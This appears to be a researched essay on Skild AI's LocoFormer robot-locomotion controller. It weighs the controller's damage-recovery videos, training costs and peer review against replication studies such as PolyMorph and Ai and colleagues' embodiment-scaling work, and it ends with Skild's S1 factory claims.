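Liu and colleagues criticize RMA's short memory, but their main results don't include RMA by name. The closest substitute is the short-memory Transformer, which has no separate estimator trained on true values. The original RMA policy fit only the A1's joints, but a version retrained with the shared joint list would have been a fair comparison. Without one, the paper can't show that LocoFormer's approach is better than RMA's at the same scale.

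RMA's short window may have been a sensible choice for a single robot. Li and colleagues, who kept to one basic design, estimated its joint limits and mass most accurately with about 50 steps of history, or one second. More history added little or made the estimates worse. A long memory probably helps mainly when the design itself is unknown, or when the robot falls before it can gather a second of evidence.

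### Sudden changes

One clear advantage of RMA's training was that its simulator changed conditions while the robot walked. LocoFormer's simulator kept each body fixed throughout an episode, which Liu and colleagues say is partly why the controller has trouble with sudden changes.

The likely mechanism is that old evidence about the body stayed accurate throughout training, so the policy wasn't trained to discount it. When a knee locks on a real robot, the memory still contains several seconds of readings from a healthy leg, which are now misleading. RMA's window would drop them after half a second. This would help explain why the robots in Skild's damage tests took seconds to recover, although no experiment has checked it.

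An obvious remedy would be to damage the simulated robots mid-episode, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues had done in *Saving the Limping*. The LocoFormer paper doesn't report any attempt to do this. Training on damaged robots would have made the September videos less striking, since much of their interest comes from the model coping with faults it had not trained on.

### Cost and scope

According to Liu and colleagues, LocoFormer took about 500 times as much computation to train as a policy for one robot. They argue that this is efficient because, spread over 100,000 simulated robots, it averages 0.005 days of training per robot instead of one day. But those robots exist only in simulation, and the model saves computation on real robots only after it has replaced about 500 separate policies. A better argument for the extra computation is that a robot running a single-robot policy may flip over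 when it loses its calves.

Rytz, Ly and Havoutis (2026) write in *Learning Perceptive Platform Adaptive Locomotion Controllers for Quadrupedal Robots* that LocoFormer trains across dozens of GPUs (graphics processors) and that this makes the approach less practical for real-world use. The objection is fair for a university lab that wants to reproduce or modify the model. It applies less to someone who only wants to run it, because the training happens once and the finished controller runs fast enough to control a moving robot.

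Liu and colleagues also trained smaller versions with fewer layers on fewer GPUs, which performed worse than the full model but still showed clear signs of adapting and of working on new robots. Another way to reduce computation is to give the policy a description of the robot's body instead of making it infer one. *PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) used each robot's design file this way and trained a shared walking policy in about 2.7 days on a single GPU, but a design file doesn't include later damage such as a broken leg.

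The method is also limited by its range of bodies, because people designed the generator by hand. Engineers already know which joints and proportions are sensible to vary in legged robots, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a similar range of variations may be hard to design for other skills. They suggest that language models might eventually generate the training tasks.

The researchers tested the method only on locomotion, though they expect it to work for other low-level skills that can be simulated at scale. Pathak mentioned the broken-limb results in an August 2026 interview about S1, Skild's later model for handling objects. Wessling (2026), in *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*, reported that those results came from an earlier version of the company's model and that Skild had not yet had time to scale S1 to humanoids.

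## How the videos were received and what outsiders have tested

Tangermann, who covered the September 2025 videos for the news site Futurism, called the chainsaw clip "as disconcerting as it is impressive". He grouped it with other footage of people kicking, punching and dragging robots, and added, half-jokingly, that he wouldn't want to be at the robots' mercy if they ever became more intelligent than people. He was impressed that one controller could apparently run almost any body, even a badly damaged one.

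Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the AI safety group Palisade Research, took the demonstration as a sign of fast progress. "Deep learning is coming for robotics," he wrote in a post that Tangermann quotes. Ladish thought it plausible that AI will overtake people at strategic thinking around the same time as robots overtake the human body at most tasks. If robots lag behind, he expected superhuman AI to help them catch up quickly. The videos support his first remark reasonably well, since a learned policy coped with damage it hadn't been trained on. They are weak evidence about timing, because hobbling across a floor is far short of most of what human bodies can do. His prediction about superhuman AI doesn't depend on Skild's results.

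Skild's investors praised it, but they had a financial stake and were mostly talking about the company as a whole. Dennis Chang of SoftBank Investment Advisers, whose group led the January 2026 funding round, called Skild's work "foundational technology for physical AI", according to The Robot Report. In July 2024, more than a year before Skild published the damage tests, Stephanie Zhan of Sequoia Capital, another investor, wrote about Pathak's strengths in computer vision and deep learning, according to Fortune (2026).

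Tangermann quoted no roboticists, and the business coverage relied on Skild's founders and investors. Roboticists with no stake in the company have discussed LocoFormer in their research papers, but they addressed the method and the resources it requires, not the videos.

Skild's slogan, that "nothing can stop" the brain, came with a condition: "If the bot can move, the Brain will move it". That makes the claim hard to disprove, because whenever a damaged robot fails, someone can argue that it was no longer able to move. A fair test would need to establish separately what the damaged body could do, for example by training a specialist policy on that exact body. Liu and colleagues trained such specialists for ten intact robots in simulation, but they report none for the damaged ones. The failure cases they published contradict the plain reading of the slogan.

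### How to read a robot video

At a Fortune conference in December 2025, Zhan warned that viral clips of humanoids don't show how developers trained the robot or whether it works outside a controlled setting. At the same event, Pathak played a clip of a Skild robot skipping down a sidewalk and pointed out that "apart from the ground, the robot is not interacting with anything" (Gordon, 2025, *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard*).

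By Pathak's own standard, the damage tests also measured body control, not the interaction with the world that he considers hardest. The robot without calves had to find a new way to push against the floor, but it didn't have to look where it was going or handle an object.

In NYU's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot*, Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at the university, said that if no single shot captures a whole task, the robot is usually not performing it well. He added that "we always require uncut footage in scientific papers". He was discussing a Tesla video of its Optimus humanoid, not Skild, and observed that the video's only continuous shot longer than a few seconds showed a slow walk on flat ground. Every other shot cut away after two or three seconds.

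A convincing video of Skild's severed-leg test would be a single shot that starts before the robot's first step, runs through the 7–8 seconds in which it made no progress, and continues for several meters of walking. A cut could hide a fall or a person repositioning the robot. For the robot that learned to walk upright by its third trial, viewers would need to see every trial in order, because the claim is that it improved from one to the next.

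Even uncut footage can't show how many attempts the team made. In a September 2026 post about deployment, Skild AI explained this problem clearly. A successful clip can look exactly the same whether the robot succeeds 5%, 10% or 99% of the time, because "you can just keep shooting until it works". If each take succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one good take in $n$ attempts is

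$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A robot that succeeds only 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 takes, so an afternoon of filming will probably produce a usable clip.

Nothing suggests that Skild filmed its damage tests this way, but it didn't say how many attempts it made, so viewers can't rule it out. Yet Skild had opened its September 2025 post about those tests by warning that videos shot in controlled conditions "create an illusion of competence". The company was more open about failures. Its researchers described the upright robot's first fall and published other failures, which is more than most promotional robot videos include.

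### Peer review and replication

The LocoFormer paper is better supported than a promotional video because other researchers reviewed it before Liu and colleagues presented it. Being a best-paper finalist suggests that they thought highly of it. Reviewers can judge whether a method makes sense and whether the comparisons are fair, but they don't normally repeat the experiments.

Liu and colleagues measured how well the policy controls intact robots in simulation, but they gave no trial counts or success rates for the damage tests on real robots. Peer review is therefore much stronger support for the claim that one policy can control many intact robots than for any estimate of how reliably a robot recovers from losing its calves.

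Other groups would have trouble checking either claim. The project page has videos and a citation, but it lists no code or trained weights. A developer has published an unofficial version of the LocoFormer neural network on PyPI, a public library of Python software, but marks it as a work in progress. The example on the package's page builds an untrained network and feeds it random numbers in place of sensor readings, and the page reports no training runs or robot results.

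The network is only a small part of what another team would need to reproduce the work. The team would also have to build a comparable robot generator, guess the randomization ranges and pay for the computation. It could start with a smaller copy, but a failure would be hard to interpret because the copy might simply have been too small.

### More bodies in training

Outside researchers have tested one of the main ideas behind LocoFormer, that training on more kinds of robot helps a policy control unfamiliar ones. Ai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, generated 1,012 simulated robots: 348 humanoids, 332 quadrupeds and 332 with six legs. They used 817 for training and set aside the rest, about a fifth, for testing.

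They first trained a separate expert policy for each robot by reinforcement learning, which took about five days on 160 graphics processors. Then they trained a single policy to imitate the experts, and repeated this with different fractions of the training robots, from 5% to all of them. The policy's input included a description of each robot's joints, which they generated from the robot's design file.

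With the three body types combined, the average reward on unfamiliar robots rose from 18 after training on the smallest set, about 40 robots, to nearly 30 with the full 817. More robots also meant more data, so Ai and colleagues tested whether data alone could explain the improvement by recording more movement from each robot in the smallest set. Performance soon stopped improving, so the variety of bodies mattered apart from the amount of data. Liu and colleagues report no such comparison for LocoFormer, which makes this some of the best evidence that training on varied bodies is worth the effort.

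The study by Ai and colleagues doesn't show that anyone needs 100,000 training bodies. When they trained on one body type at a time, quadrupeds and six-legged robots stopped improving at around 100 bodies, while humanoids kept getting better. But their simulated test robots came from the same generator as the training robots, and the policy had a description of each. LocoFormer controlled commercial robots without either advantage, so it probably needed more training bodies.

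The policy trained on all 817 robots also controlled a real Go2 and a real H1, neither of which was in its training set. The Go2 walked on grass, cobblestones and gravel. The H1 walked on flat ground in a laboratory, but less well. The researchers suggest that the training set needed more varied humanoids.

They then restricted one of the Go2's rear knees in software. The robot held that leg farther back and limped steadily. They limited the knee *to* 20% of its normal range according to the main text, but *by* 20% according to a figure caption, so it's unclear whether the leg was nearly stiff or kept most of its movement. Either way, the training robots had varied joint limits, so this was much closer to the training conditions than a missing calf.

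### Walking with a disabled leg

In October 2026, Oh and colleagues released PolyMorph, a single policy that comes with the numbers Skild's videos lack. They trained it on simulated robots with two, three and four legs, weighing from 11 to 135 kg, and made the three-legged robots by deleting a leg from a quadruped. They then tested it on two real quadrupeds, Raibo1 and Raibo2, both of which were in the training set.

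Each robot had to complete the same 50-meter outdoor route over slopes, steps and uneven ground. A fall, an emergency stop or any help from the operator counted as a failure. The robots succeeded in 20 of 20 trials with all four legs and in 20 of 20 as three-legged robots. Raibo2 succeeded in nine of ten trials with only two legs in use. Raibo1 succeeded in seven of ten in a three-legged arrangement not included in its training, and it failed when its swinging foot caught on branches or raised edges.

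These results are impressive, though ten trials leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 35% to 93% for seven successes in ten trials, and about 83% to 100% for 20 in 20.

In the three-legged tests, the team locked the joints of the disabled leg and left it attached. The robot carried a dead weight that the simulated three-legged robots didn't have, so even this familiar arrangement differed somewhat from training. Locking the leg is closer to an ordinary breakdown than cutting it off, because a robot with a failed motor usually still has the leg.

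PolyMorph worked from the robot's design file, and the robot stayed in one configuration for the whole route, so PolyMorph didn't have to detect a change in the robot's body. To recover from damage without help, a robot has to detect that something has changed, work out roughly what, and find a suitable gait before it falls over. PolyMorph and the policy from Ai and colleagues are good evidence that one network can find suitable gaits for many bodies. They leave the first two steps largely untested, and LocoFormer has such a long memory because of those steps.

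Engineers could have one program diagnose the fault and update the description that a separate policy like PolyMorph uses. The module that Li and colleagues added to their version of RMA already did part of this by estimating joint limits and body mass from the robot's own movement. Even earlier, in 2022, *Saving the Limping* showed that a quadruped could keep walking with a locked joint, so recovery from damage was not new when Skild filmed it.

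| Work | Fault on the real robot | Help in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Saving the Limping* (2022) | One joint locked | Training on locked joints | Kept walking |
| Ai and colleagues (2025) | One knee restricted | Robot's description, training on varied joint limits | Steady limp |
| Liu and colleagues (2025) | Calves removed, knee locked or wheels disabled | None specific to the fault | Recovered on video, no trial counts |
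| Li and colleagues (2026) | Front leg restricted to 30% or 10% of normal range | Training on restricted joints | 8 of 10 at 30%, 3 of 10 at 10% |
| Oh and colleagues (2026) | One leg locked | Robot's description, training with a leg missing | 20 of 20, or 7 of 10 in an arrangement absent from training |

The success rates can't be compared because the robots, routes and faults differed. Still, every experiment here with a trial count prepared the policy in some way for the fault. LocoFormer attempted the hardest version of the problem, but there is no success rate for it.

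PolyMorph's tests also show why guessing one would be risky. In simulation, Oh and colleagues compared it with URMA, the network design that Ai and colleagues had extended. URMA did well on some of the training robots but fell or otherwise failed on some unfamiliar ones, including a three-legged Raibo1. PolyMorph handled those, but Oh and colleagues acknowledge that it too becomes unreliable when a body differs strongly from the training set. They discuss LocoFormer as related work but didn't test it. One reason may be that it has no official implementation, since they had official code for both of the rival methods they tested.

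### Factories and S1

Since the damage tests, Skild has grown mainly by selling software for more ordinary work. The Robot Report cited the company's statement that revenue rose from zero to about $30 million within a few months of 2025. *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue* (Popa, 2026) reported more than three times that figure by September 2026. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a run rate projects current sales over a full year, and both come from the company. Many robotics demonstrations don't lead to sales, but these figures do show that Skild has paying customers.

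Tutova (2026), in *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here*, reports that Skild has hundreds of robots in factories. Gupta's best example is an NVIDIA factory in Houston. According to Crow (2026), in *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain*, Gupta said that an earlier model needed three days of data collection to reach 95% accuracy there, while S1 needed three hours of data and was now at 98.9%.

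If "accuracy" means the share of actions that succeed, failures fell from 50 per thousand to 11. That would be a valuable improvement for a factory, but Gupta didn't specify the number of attempts or what counted as a success. NVIDIA has also invested in Skild, so it isn't a fully independent customer. Three hours of data is much more than the single video Skild advertises for S1, which suggests factory work still requires some preparation for each task. Gupta expected S1 to be ready for wider installation in 2027.

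In its own tests of S1 on handling objects, Skild AI compared two models trained on the same 100,000 hours of data, one that followed a video demonstration and one that followed written instructions. On unfamiliar tasks, the first succeeded at 66% of steps and the second at 9%. These figures are not the share of whole tasks, such as cooking a pancake, that the robot finished by itself. When a step failed, people stepped in so that the robot could attempt the remaining steps. If a task had ten steps and each succeeded independently 66% of the time, the robot would finish it without help in only about 1.6% of attempts. Real steps aren't independent, and S1 often retries after a mistake, so the true figure may be much higher.

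*Skild AI launches S1*, a post on DataNorth's company blog, points out that Skild has released no weights, technical report or trial counts for the model. The benchmark is internal, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

In the robustness tests, Skild moved objects, swapped them for others and changed the lighting. In the test closest to changing the robot's body, Skild placed objects so that the robot had to do half of the actions with the opposite arm. Performance dropped significantly when the video showed the task done with the original arm. Both arms still worked, but a robot with one broken arm would face a similar problem.

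Skild has since used the S1 name for whole-body movement as well. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) describes robots that trained on drills based on human movements, practiced against one another for more than 140 simulated years, and then played real soccer. Soccer is a demanding test of balance and coordination, but the policy has a long time to prepare for a known game, whereas LocoFormer had only a few seconds in the damage tests to adapt to a body it had never controlled.
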